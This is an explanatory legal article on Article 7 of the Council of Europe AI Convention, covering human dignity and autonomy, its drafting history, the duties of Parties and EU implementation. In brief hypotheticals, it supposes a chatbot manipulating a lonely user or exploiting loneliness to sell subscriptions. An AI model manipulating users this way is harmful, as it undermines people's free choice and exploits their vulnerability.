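# Human dignity and individual autonomy in the Council of Europe AI Convention (Article 7)

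## The treaty and the text of Article 7

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, formally titled "Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", dates from 2024. Article 7 requires every Party to the treaty to have measures that respect human dignity and individual autonomy when people design, supply, use or retire AI systems. Human dignity means the inherent worth of every person and the treatment people are owed because of it. Individual autonomy means a person's capacity for self-determination.

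The Convention is number 225 in the Council of Europe's treaty series. The organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe presents it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind on AI. It has not entered into force, so Article 7 is not yet binding.

### The Council of Europe and its treaties

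The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. Ten countries founded it in 1949. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950, which the European Court of Human Rights applies.

People often confuse the Council of Europe with the European Union, partly because two EU bodies have similar names, the European Council and the Council of the European Union. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, as do non-EU countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The EU can pass regulations that apply directly in its member states, such as the 2024 AI Act, but the Council of Europe cannot legislate for its members. Its Committee of Ministers, on which the member governments sit, adopts the text of a treaty, and each state then decides whether to be bound by it.

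Countries outside Europe can also join the AI Convention. A note by the Council of Europe's treaty office (2025) lists eleven non-member states that took part in drafting the treaty. Seven are in the Americas (Canada, the United States, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others are Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The EU negotiated in its own right.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general principles and duties and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements. It still binds the states that join it. In the Preamble, the signatories recognise the Convention's "framework character" and leave room for further instruments on specific issues (Council of Europe, 2024).

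Article 7 is deliberately broad, and the Convention contains no list of forbidden AI systems. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), the official commentary published with the Convention, says that the treaty's principles were written at a high level of generality so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances change. The report can help readers understand the treaty, but its opening paragraphs say that it is not an authoritative interpretation.

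### The wording

Article 7 is a single sentence of 25 words in English, the shortest article in its chapter. Each Party must adopt or maintain "measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy", and these measures must apply to activities within the lifecycle of AI systems.

The duty falls on a "Party", meaning a state or the EU, once it has ratified the Convention and the Convention is in force for it. Companies and developers are not Parties, so a person who believes that a chatbot manipulated them into a bad decision has no obvious claim under Article 7 against the chatbot's maker. They would ordinarily have to rely on law that their own country has adopted or maintained. The word "maintained" allows a Party to point to laws it already had.

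Article 7 does not define dignity or autonomy, and neither does any other article. The French text is as authentic as the English, so the English wording alone does not settle every question.

Article 7 lacks the qualifiers found in neighbouring articles, which makes it look, on a quick reading, like the strictest of the principles. Article 8 calls for "adequate" transparency and oversight, tailored to contexts and risks. Article 10 ties equality and non-discrimination to applicable international and domestic law, and Article 11 does much the same for privacy and personal data. Under Article 12, Parties promote the reliability of AI systems "as appropriate".

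There are two reasons to doubt that reading. First, Article 6 governs the whole chapter and requires each Party to implement the principles in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system, so a good deal of flexibility applies to Article 7 whether or not its text mentions it. Second, the references to existing law in Articles 10 and 11 limit those articles, but they also direct lawyers to the statutes and case law on discrimination and data protection. Article 7 refers to no such body of law, which leaves more of its content open to argument.

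### AI systems and their lifecycle

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that may influence a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit.

Whether a program meets the definition depends mostly on whether it "infers" something from its input. If a welfare office uses a program to reject every applicant whose income exceeds a limit set by officials, the program is ordinary software. If the program has learned from ten years of past cases to score applicants for the risk of fraud, it makes inferences from its input and is an AI system. The Explanatory Report draws the line in roughly the same place, contrasting AI with simpler software that runs on rules defined solely by people. Chatbots and image generators also qualify,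 since "content" is among the listed outputs.

The drafters took this definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, so that different international instruments would use the same terms. The OECD had revised its version on 8 November 2023. A Party may make the definition more precise in its domestic law but may not narrow it.

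Article 7 concerns the autonomy of people, but Article 2 uses the word in a different sense. Its final sentence notes that AI systems differ in their "levels of autonomy", meaning how far they can operate without human involvement.

Article 3 limits the Convention to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it contains exemptions for national security, national defence and some research. A system can therefore meet the definition and still fall outside the treaty. A chess program is an AI system on most accounts, but a government would rarely have to do anything about it under Article 7.

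The other technical phrase in Article 7 is "activities within the lifecycle". The Convention leaves it undefined, again on purpose: the drafters thought that the relevant activities would vary with the technology and change over time. They explain in the Explanatory Report that they meant to cover everything from the design of a system to its retirement, whoever does it. Their examples, which draw on OECD work, are:

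- planning and design
- collecting and processing data
- developing the system, which includes building a model or fine-tuning an existing one (training it further for a particular task)
- testing, verification and validation
- supplying the system or making it available for use
- deployment
- operation and monitoring
- retirement

These activities need not happen in that order, and a substantial change to the system can restart them. The drafters add that the word "within" has no limiting effect.

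The phrase ties Article 7 to what people do with a system, including how they use its output. In the welfare office, the fraud score could affront an applicant's dignity, but so could an earlier decision about which details of applicants' private lives to collect, or a manager's later instruction to stop reading the files of anyone with a high score. A government that examined only the accuracy of the scores would overlook much of what the article covers.

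### Where Article 7 stands in the Convention

The Convention has a preamble and 36 articles in eight chapters.

| Chapter | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1–3 | Purpose, definition of an AI system, scope |
| II | 4–5 | General duties on human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law |
| III | 6–13 | Principles, beginning with Article 7 after a general clause in Article 6 |
| IV | 14–15 | Remedies and procedural safeguards |
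| V | 16 | Managing risks and adverse impacts |
| VI | 17–22 | Implementation |
| VII | 23–26 | Follow-up, co-operation and oversight |
| VIII | 27–36 | Final clauses |

Dignity and autonomy are the first of seven principles, followed by transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and personal data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. The Explanatory Report describes human dignity as the universally agreed basis of human rights and says that its place at the head of the chapter highlights the global character of the treaty. This placement is symbolic, because no clause in the Convention ranks the principles, and Article 7 doesn't override Article 8 or Article 12 by coming before them.

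The Preamble also mentions human dignity once and individual autonomy twice. The signatories first express concern that some AI activities may undermine "human dignity and individual autonomy", along with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Two paragraphs later, they oppose the use of AI for repression, including surveillance and censorship that erode privacy and individual autonomy.

Among the treaty's articles, only Article 7 mentions human dignity and individual autonomy. Article 1, on the treaty's purpose, refers only to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The same three terms recur throughout the later chapters, which limits how much those chapters help someone relying on Article 7. Article 16 requires Parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. Parties must take the Chapter III principles into account, including dignity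 and autonomy, but the impacts they have to consider are those on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 14 is narrower because it provides for remedies only for violations of human rights. If the welfare applicant complained only that the office had treated them without dignity, they would have to show that this treatment also violated a human right before they could rely on Article 14.

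Enforcement is mostly domestic. Each Party must set up or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance (Article 26). Each must also report to a Conference of the Parties, a periodic meeting of all the states that have joined, within two years of becoming a Party and regularly after that (Articles 23 and 24). The Conference can make recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. The Convention creates no court of its own. If two Parties disagree about what Article 7 means, they must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice (Article 29).

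### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A state joins a treaty like this one in stages. By signing, its government approves the text and signals that it intends to continue the process. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks after several treaties itself, states that signing a treaty subject to ratification does not establish consent to be bound. Signing does oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty requires little under Article 7. A signatory must not sabotage the Convention, but it has probably not breached the duty if it takes no measures at all on dignity and autonomy.

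Ratification is the step by which a state consents to be bound, usually after its parliament has approved the treaty. The Council of Europe advises governments that a state can ratify at any time after signing, and some never do.

Even ratification has no immediate effect if too few others have ratified. According to the Council of Europe's treaty glossary, a treaty enters into force when "a sufficient number of States" have consented to be bound. Article 30 of the AI Convention, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Once three more months have passed, the Convention enters into force on the first day of the following month.

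Commentators sometimes confuse these stages. For example, CADE's *Council of Europe adopts first-ever international treaty on AI* incorrectly describes the Convention as binding "signatory states", and some websites mistakenly say it is already in force.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, as it stood on 23 October 2026, lists 21 signatories. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Five are non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The last is the EU, and no EU country has signed in its own name. Ten of the 21 signed on the opening day in September 2024, and Albania, the most recent, signed on 15 June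 2026.

The Dutch list shows one ratification, by the EU. The EU ratified in Chișinău on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October 2026, according to the October page of the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November page, as it stood on 26 November, shows no further signature or ratification of the Convention.

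Two of the five required ratifications are therefore in place. Bosnia and Herzegovina's also counts towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, but the EU's does not, because the EU is not a member. Three more signatories must ratify, including at least two member states. Ratifications by Canada, Japan and the United States would bring the total to five, but the Convention would still not enter into force because none of them is a member state.

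If the last ratification needed arrived on 15 January 2027, the three-month waiting period would end on 15 April and the Convention would enter into force on 1 May. Article 7 would have no Parties until then. No state can exclude Article 7 when it ratifies the Convention, because Article 34 permits only one reservation, which concerns the division of powers within federal states.

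## How Article 7 was drafted

Two committees of the Council of Europe prepared the Convention. The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) examined whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain from 2019 to 2021. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), first met in April 2022 and negotiated the text. CAHAI's early proposals on dignity and autonomy filled several pages and included rights that individuals could invoke, but the CAI's final version of Article 7 is one sentence addressed to states.

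### The Feasibility Study

CAHAI set out its first ideas in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* of 17 December 2020. Near the start, the *Feasibility Study* lists common worries about AI: discrimination, pervasive surveillance, weaker human agency (the capacity to form an opinion and act on it), distorted information, interference in elections, digital exclusion and a harmful "attention economy" (the business of keeping users on a service for as long as possible). It gives agency no more emphasis than the other six.

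In the chapter on risks, CAHAI goes through the ECHR right by right. It discusses autonomy mainly under Article 8, on private life, which it divides into general privacy, personal integrity, and identity and autonomy. CAHAI warns about systems that use a person's face, gait, voice or heart rate to predict and influence behaviour. It also warns that constant tracking may lead people to adapt to a norm nobody has formally imposed, for instance by staying away from a peaceful demonstration or avoiding certain books. In the part on democracy, CAHAI adds that targeted disinformation can undermine the agency and autonomy voters need to make a meaningful choice in elections.

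Loss of self-determination is one concern in CAHAI's study, but not its organising idea. When CAHAI discusses biased hiring tools or opaque risk scores in criminal courts, it objects on grounds of equality or fair procedure. The gaps it finds in existing law concern human control, technical robustness and transparency.

Autonomy is more prominent in chapter 7, where CAHAI attaches rights for individuals and duties for states to a series of principles. Human dignity is listed first, although the order has no significance, according to a footnote. CAHAI calls dignity inviolable, so a state must safeguard it even when lawfully restricting another right. It regards people as moral subjects and not "mere objects that are categorised, scored, predicted or manipulated". CAHAI derives from this a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system and a right to refuse such dealings where they could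 harm one's dignity. States would also have to reserve some tasks for humans.

Human freedom and autonomy form a separate principle, which CAHAI explains as the ability to decide in an informed way if, when and how to use AI systems. It proposes that people should have the right:

- not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that a machine makes alone
- to contest a decision that an AI system made or informed, and to have a person review it
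- to stay out of AI-enabled manipulation, profiling and prediction, even when no personal data is involved
- to choose contact with a human rather than a robot, unless there are overriding grounds against it

### The subgroup of March 2021

CAHAI's legal drafting group then passed the subject to a subgroup of government delegates, outside organisations and a representative of the Council of Europe's data protection committee. Members submitted texts over two weeks, met online for 75 minutes on 25 March 2021 and then commented in writing. The Council of Europe's *Outcome from Sub-Working Group 2* (2021) reproduces the texts, with the comments in more than 200 footnotes. The texts and comments were early working positions. Nobody voted on them, and CAHAI had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

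The Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, supplied the first text on dignity. The version the subgroup discussed would have required states to ensure respect for the dignity of people who interact with AI systems or are affected by them, during design and development as well as use. A second sentence allowed the deployment of AI only if people remained moral subjects and the system did not weaken or undermine their agency.

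That condition would have been very hard to meet. A navigation app, for example, slightly weakens a driver's agency if the driver stops choosing the route. Estonia asked whether the text really meant any weakening "at all". Russia wanted to delete the sentence because it lacked clarity and legal certainty, and the data protection representative also wanted it deleted.

Canada's main objection was to the word "ensure". A duty to ensure dignity is a duty to achieve a result, so a single system designed or used in an undignified way would seem to put the state in breach, whatever rules the state had passed. If one town's welfare office ran a degrading fraud-scoring program in defiance of national law, for example, the state would have failed in its duty. It could avoid such failures only by policing every AI system in the public and private sectors, which Canada considered unfeasible. As one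 alternative, Canada proposed that Parties should "seek to ensure" that those who design, develop and use AI do so respectfully.

Article 7 as adopted does not contain the word "ensure", while Articles 8, 9 and 11 do. Canada's argument may explain the difference, but this is an inference, since nothing in the later drafts connects it to the argument.

Estonia's strongest intervention concerned states outside Europe. According to the minutes, someone at the meeting urged the drafters to consider other states that might want to join the negotiations. Estonia understood this as a remark about dignity and strongly disagreed. It argued that dignity underlies the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as well as the European understanding of rights, so a country that did not accept it would not be meeting international standards. It said there was "no justification for making any concessions" to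 such countries. Estonia suggested a general clause modelled on the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on biomedicine, whose parties undertake to protect the dignity and identity of all human beings.

Russia, then still a member state, proposed a shorter article. It kept the duty to ensure respect for dignity, with an optional phrase about physical and mental integrity, and moved the language on moral subjects, agency and reserved tasks to an explanatory report. The Convention similarly pairs a short article with a longer commentary, but this is weak evidence of Russian influence because Council of Europe treaties commonly come with an explanatory report.

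Russia and Estonia also disagreed about whether dignity is a right, and Article 7 does not describe it as one. CAHAI had called dignity an absolute right in the Council of Europe's feasibility study. Russia replied that neither the ECHR nor the main UN human rights instruments list a "right to human dignity". Estonia wanted the treaty to recognise dignity both as a right in itself and as the foundation of other rights.

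On autonomy, Russia proposed a separate article that would require human oversight wherever AI risked violating human rights or causing unjust harm. Canada found the phrase "safeguard human autonomy" vague, because it could refer to the people affected by a system or to the officials who use it. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, wanted to protect both the people affected by an AI system and those who operate it and wish to depart from its results.

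Much of the paper discusses possible new rights. The Conference of INGOs proposed a right to choose not to interact with an AI system, with at least an opt-out where prior consent was not feasible. Luxembourg's delegate pointed out that a word processor's autocorrect might count as AI, and that offering no opt-out from it seemed acceptable. Estonia rejected any general right of this kind. It worried about the burden of maintaining parallel services without AI, and preferred a right to human review of decisions. It also noted that CAHAI had confused matters in 2020 by labelling human review a "right to opt out".

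Belgium proposed a right to human contact and a right to autonomy and self-determination. Both drew partly on a 2017 recommendation by the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians. The recommendation had suggested a right to human contact and a right not to be manipulated. Estonia doubted that anyone has a right to human contact as such, but thought a narrower version for elderly and disabled people receiving care could work in practice. The right to self-determination would have let people opt out of manipulation, profiling and prediction by AI. Luxembourg's delegate wondered whether this would give everyone a right to a non-personalised version of Amazon or of their newspaper. Russia called the right excessive and noted that the Council of Europe's data protection treaty did not go that far.

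The AI Transparency Institute, a non-governmental organisation, proposed a right to the protection of attention, arguing that services built to maximise screen time cause addiction and raise public health costs. Estonia replied that attention cannot be defined clearly enough for a legal text. Luxembourg's delegate thought the issue very important but could not see what states would have to do about it.

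These exchanges stemmed from a disagreement about whether AI makes new human rights necessary. According to the minutes, caution was needed because many of the proposals might only interpret existing rights. ALLAI accepted this for some cases but thought that existing rights leave gaps, and it listed a right to "human autonomy, agency and oversight over impactful AI" among those that might be necessary. Canada suggested that states could often reach the same goals through legislation or administrative policy without creating a right.

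### From principle to article

CAHAI adopted its final recommendations at a meeting that ended on 2 December 2021. They appear in the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). By then, the cautious position had gained support. CAHAI wanted to tailor rights to AI only where careful examination showed that existing standards could not protect people sufficiently. It still favoured a combination of individual rights and state duties "where feasible and necessary".

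In this paper, CAHAI described dignity as the universally agreed basis of human rights, a formula also used in the Explanatory Report, and thought it made "particularly good sense" to use the concept in the treaty. The chapter on fundamental principles does not mention autonomy. The closest recommendations, later in the paper, are human oversight of AI systems in general and, for the public sector, a mandatory right to human review unless overriding grounds exclude it.

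On 30 June 2022, the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to write a treaty that focused on "general common principles", was conducive to innovation and was open to non-member states, according to a timeline that includes the Council of Europe's announcement of the Convention. The CAI Chair's first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has the same date. Its preamble repeats six of the seven worries from 2020, including the weakening of human agency, but leaves out the attention economy. Human dignity appears only in the opening words of Article 5, as something for the Parties to bear in mind. None of the ten specific duties that follow is about dignity or autonomy.

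The zero draft would, however, have banned some practices that CAHAI had associated with indignity. It would have barred public authorities from using biometrics to identify or categorise people or to infer their emotions. It would also have prohibited certain kinds of social scoring, in which a person's past behaviour or personal characteristics determine their access to essential services. These bans overlap with CAHAI's complaint about people being "categorised" and "scored", although the Chair did not present them as rules on dignity.

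Dignity and autonomy first had their own article in the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January. Article 9 obliged Parties to take "the necessary measures to preserve individual freedom, human dignity and autonomy". It specifically mentioned the ability to reach informed decisions free from undue influence and manipulation that might harm freedom of expression, democratic participation or other human rights. The duty concerned the "inappropriate application" of an AI system. The draft no longer contained the two bans and called only for Parties to provide for the possibility of a ban or moratorium.

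The same month, the CAI excluded civil society organisations from its drafting group. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, one of those affected, said it had contributed to the work for more than two years. Another observer, Global Partners Digital (GPD), had to rely on public documents when it commented on the draft in April. GPD's *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) cites Article 9 with approval as one of the provisions that protect human rights, and proposes no change to it.

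The next official text, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, nevertheless dropped Article 9. It moved dignity and autonomy to Article 1, which gave the treaty's purpose as making AI activities fully consistent with respect for "human dignity and individual autonomy" as well as human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The passage on manipulation went to Article 6, on democratic processes.

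The second change narrowed the protection. Under the January text, a chatbot's manipulation of a lonely user might have been covered if it harmed any relevant human right. The July version protected decisions only in the context of public debate and democratic processes, so it would not normally have covered manipulation of people in their private lives or as consumers.

Article 1 of the July draft carries an asterisk, which marks a proposal by the Chair that the committee had not yet discussed. The negotiating states had therefore not agreed at that stage to make dignity part of the treaty's purpose, so they did not change their minds when it was later left out.

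The separate article was back by the end of the second reading. In the Council of Europe's draft of 18 December 2023 it is Article 6, headed "Human dignity and individual autonomy", and its wording is almost final. "Preserve" has become "respect", though the legal effect of this change depends on how one reads the duty as a whole. "Take the necessary measures" has become "adopt or maintain measures". The draft omits individual freedom and the explanation of what autonomy requires. The article now covers all activities within the lifecycle of AI systems, not just their inappropriate application. It therefore applies to more conduct than the January text but gives governments much less guidance on what to do.

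Article 1 of the same draft no longer mentions dignity and autonomy, and the document contains no explanation for the change. The negotiators most likely moved the reference rather than rejected it, since the new article appeared in the same draft. They may also have wanted the statement of purpose to match the CAI's mandate, which refers only to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Both explanations are inferences, and both could be true.

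The new article seems to have caused little disagreement. The December draft has many square brackets around disputed words, including in the articles on privacy, accountability and reliability, but the article on dignity and autonomy has none. The preamble's sentence about AI undermining dignity and autonomy is still in brackets.

Those brackets were gone by March 2024, when the Committee of Ministers sent the text to the Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) has a new Article 6, the general clause on implementing the principles, so dignity and autonomy became Article 7. The only change to Article 7 in this last stage was from "related to" to "in relation to".

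### What became of the proposed rights

Most of the rights that the subgroup discussed in 2021 either never reached a draft treaty or lost their force during the negotiations.

| Proposed right | Last draft with a close equivalent | What the Convention contains |
|---|---|---|
| To opt out of AI systems generally | None | No equivalent |
| To have contact with a human | July 2023 | No equivalent |
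| To have a person review a decision | January 2023 | Unspecified procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights (Article 15) |
| To be free from AI manipulation | December 2023, in brackets | Measures that seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, as part of democratic processes (Article 5) |
| To self-determination | None as a right | A state duty to respect individual autonomy (Article 7) |
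| To protection of attention | None | No equivalent |
| To know that one is dealing with AI | Kept | States "seek to ensure" notification, as appropriate for the context (Article 15) |
| To contest a decision | Kept | Information sufficient to contest it, and a way to complain (Article 14) |

Human review disappeared from the drafts in stages. The zero draft and its January 2023 revision contained a right to human review of decisions affecting human rights. In July 2023 the Chair replaced it with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights". The December draft mentioned the importance of human review, with "oversight" as an alternative, but only in an introductory phrase that was gone by March 2024.

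The option of dealing with a human lasted longer. All three drafts up to July 2023 required states to provide it "where appropriate", in addition to or instead of the AI system. This was the closest the negotiators came to the opt-out that the Conference of INGOs had wanted, and it would have mattered to someone whose unusual case a welfare office's chatbot could not handle. The CAI removed the option in the December draft, which also restored the article on dignity and autonomy. Under that draft, the same person could expect at most a notice that the chatbot is not human.

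## What Article 7 obliges a Party to do

The negotiators removed most of the concrete rights, so the force of Article 7 depends heavily on general clauses elsewhere in the Convention. Article 3 determines whose activities a Party must address, and Article 1(2) guides how much it must do about them. Article 14 covers remedies, Article 16 covers risk management, and Article 24 covers reporting.

### Public authorities and private actors

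A Party must apply the whole Convention, including Article 7, to the AI activities of its public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf (Article 3(1)(a)). Under the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, public authorities include every public body, from municipalities to supranational organisations, and private persons who exercise official powers. The rule also covers companies that provide services under a public contract. Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this follows the general law of state responsibility. If a welfare office hires a company to run its fraud-scoring program, the state remains responsible for what the company does with it.

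For all other private actors, a Party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose (Article 3(1)(b)). It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which include Article 7, to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can amend the declaration at any time. According to the Explanatory Report, merely acknowledging a risk does not address it, but administrative or voluntary measures may be enough.

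Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because both give a Party a wide choice of measures. The difference is clearer for Article 7. Article 1 states the Convention's purpose in terms of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a Party that chose "other appropriate measures" could argue that it has no duty to act when a company's AI offends someone's dignity without affecting any of the three. An opponent could reply that the preamble, which helps to establish the Convention's purpose, expresses concern about dignity and autonomy. A Party that chose the first option could not make this argument for having no duty to act.

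The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces the declarations that three signatories had made by 23 October 2026. Norway's one-sentence declaration applies Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors, without exceptions or reference to any particular law.

The EU also chose the first option, but it will apply the principles "through the implementation of" its AI Act, and other EU law may contribute. Its declaration covers private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them. It doesn't mention design, data collection or retirement, which are also part of an AI system's lifecycle. This may make little difference in practice, because the AI Act also regulates how companies develop some systems.

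Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify them. It also excluded the territory under Russian occupation until it regains control there.

### Security, defence and research

Article 3 contains three exemptions. A Party need not apply the Convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The Convention does not cover matters of national defence, in wording that the drafters took from the Council of Europe's Statute. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

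The security exemption depends on the purpose of an activity, not on who carries it out. Ordinary law enforcement remains within the Convention as long as national security is not at stake. Article 7 would not require a state to do anything if its intelligence service used an AI interviewer to vet agents, but it would apply if a police force used the same product to recruit traffic officers.

The research exemption is also limited. Once a system becomes available for use, the drafters expect its earlier design and development to comply with the Convention in principle. Even before then, the exemption may not cover a developer who tests an unfinished interview tool on real applicants, because the test could affect the applicants' rights.

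### "Respect", "ensure" and "promote"

Lawyers often divide a state's human rights duties into three: to respect a right by not violating it, to protect it from violation by others, and to fulfil it through positive steps. The drafters use this division in their commentary on Article 4. If "respect" had the same narrow meaning in Article 7, a Party would mainly have to restrain its own officials.

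The French version makes it unlikely that Article 7 only requires a Party to restrain its own conduct. In the bilingual treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024), Parties take measures "en faveur du respect" (in favour of respect) of dignity and autonomy, and such measures can concern anyone's behaviour. This wider reading also suits the English text, since a duty to adopt measures requires more than restraint. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter who cannot otherwise resolve a difference between two authentic texts should adopt the meaning that best reconciles them.

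The verbs in the neighbouring articles differ in both languages:

| Article | English | French | Object of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | to respect | en faveur du respect | Human dignity and individual autonomy |
| 8 | to ensure | pour veiller à ce que | Transparency and oversight requirements are in place |
| 9 | to ensure | pour garantir | Accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts |
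| 11 | to ensure | pour garantir | Protection of privacy and personal data, with effective safeguards |
| 12 | to promote | pour promouvoir | Reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs |

Compliance with Article 7 is harder to check than compliance with Articles 8, 9 and 11. An outsider can find out whether a country has transparency requirements for AI, but has no comparable way to test whether it has measures "to respect" dignity.

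Even a duty to "ensure" does not guarantee against all harm. Stoyanova argues that harm alone does not put a state in breach of human rights law. It also matters whether the state knew or should have known of the risk and could reasonably have prevented the harm. On this view, "ensure" would have been less demanding than Canada feared during CAHAI's preparatory work, before there was a draft treaty.

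A Party with no relevant measures at all would breach Article 7. Article 12's duty to "promote" is weaker than Article 7's duty to "respect", partly because Article 12 adds "as appropriate", so a government might conclude that it needs no measures.

### Existing law can be enough

The drafters chose "adopt or maintain" so that a Party could comply through new measures, existing ones or both. The Explanatory Report lists many acceptable forms, including legislation, industry agreements, guidance, circulars, internal procedures and court judgments. The measures need not mention AI, so a law on data protection or discrimination may help a Party comply with Article 7 even if it was passed before AI was widely used.

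In the drafters' view, it is "crucial" that each Party assess the risks in a given context, including imbalances of power, before deciding whether its existing measures are adequate. Suppose a country's rules on the fair treatment of job applicants apply only to interviews conducted by people. The assessment should reveal that interviews conducted by AI systems are not covered, and the government would then have to extend the rules or find another solution. The treaty text does not set out this sequence, but a Party could hardly follow Article 1(2) without some such assessment.

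Article 1(2) requires Parties to grade their measures, as necessary, by the severity and probability of adverse impacts. A government may do very little about software that recommends films and much more about software that assesses asylum claims. Each Party decides how to balance the competing interests, and may take its national AI agenda into account.

The first draft of 2022 distinguished between significant and unacceptable levels of risk, but negotiators dropped these categories early, so the Convention does not classify any use of AI as high-risk. But the Explanatory Report names some uses that could lead to human rights violations, including welfare benefits, credit decisions, policing and staff recruitment.

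### Risk management, reports and remedies

Article 7 takes practical effect mainly through Article 16, which requires Parties to take dignity and autonomy into account when they design their risk management measures. These measures must include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system's first use and consideration of the views of people whose rights it may affect. A regulator could therefore ask a developer to document how it considered users' autonomy.

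A Party may limit this work by concentrating on certain predefined categories of AI system and by adjusting the requirements to what different companies can manage. It must also assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but under the Explanatory Report each Party decides whether a use is incompatible and how to respond.

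Article 24 requires Parties to report on what they have done for the public and private sectors under Article 3, but they don't have to account for Article 7 separately. The Conference of the Parties will choose the format of the reports. If it includes a heading for each principle, every government will have to write something about dignity and autonomy, but if governments can write what they like, some will probably leave the subject out.

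Any recommendations the Conference makes on interpreting Article 7 will not be binding, but the drafters expect Parties to take them into account in good faith.

Article 14 requires remedies only for violations of human rights, so a breach of Article 7 alone gives a person no claim under the treaty. Even for human rights violations, a Party only has to provide remedies to the extent that its international obligations already require them. The documentation duties in Article 14 and the procedural safeguards in Article 15 apply only where an AI system has or could have a significant effect. Stoyanova objects that human rights law does not normally make remedies depend on the significance of the harm. Article 22 allows a Party to give wider protection than the Convention requires, so a Party could create an individual right to complain about undignified treatment by AI.

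### The HUDERIA method

Governments and companies can use the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) to assess risks. The CAI developed it from a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It is voluntary, and the CAI does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the Convention. A team that follows it analyses the system and its context, consults people who may be affected, assesses the impacts and plans how to reduce them. For each impact, the team considers how serious it would be, how many people it would affect and for how long, whether it is reversible, and how likely it is.

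Early on, the team answers six "zero questions" to help decide whether to build or deploy the system. These cover AI's suitability for the problem, the deployer's needs, fairness between groups, data quality, available resources and the potential for misuse, but none mentions dignity or autonomy.

The question about suitability is still useful for Article 7, because the team has to consider whether existing methods would work better. An employer planning to buy an AI interviewer would have to explain why human interviewers were inadequate.

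After this first analysis, a team may stop if the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or if the effects would be insignificant. Whether it stops may therefore depend on how it classifies an indignity. The assessment continues if the team regards an applicant's humiliation as a possible interference with private life, but might stop if the team regards it as poor customer service.

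### How the EU plans to comply

The EU intends to implement the Convention exclusively through the AI Act and, where applicable, other EU law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) lists principles and obligations that the AI Act already covers, such as human rights, reliability, accountability, data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. The list does not include dignity or autonomy, though it isn't exhaustive, so the omission may mean nothing. But Stoyanova notes that the AI Act refers to dignity and autonomy in its preamble and not in its articles.

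The closest match is the ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the AI Act. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This protects autonomy directly, but only in serious cases. A companion chatbot that exploited a user's loneliness to sell a cheap subscription might not cause enough harm for the ban to apply, even though it interfered with the user's free choice.

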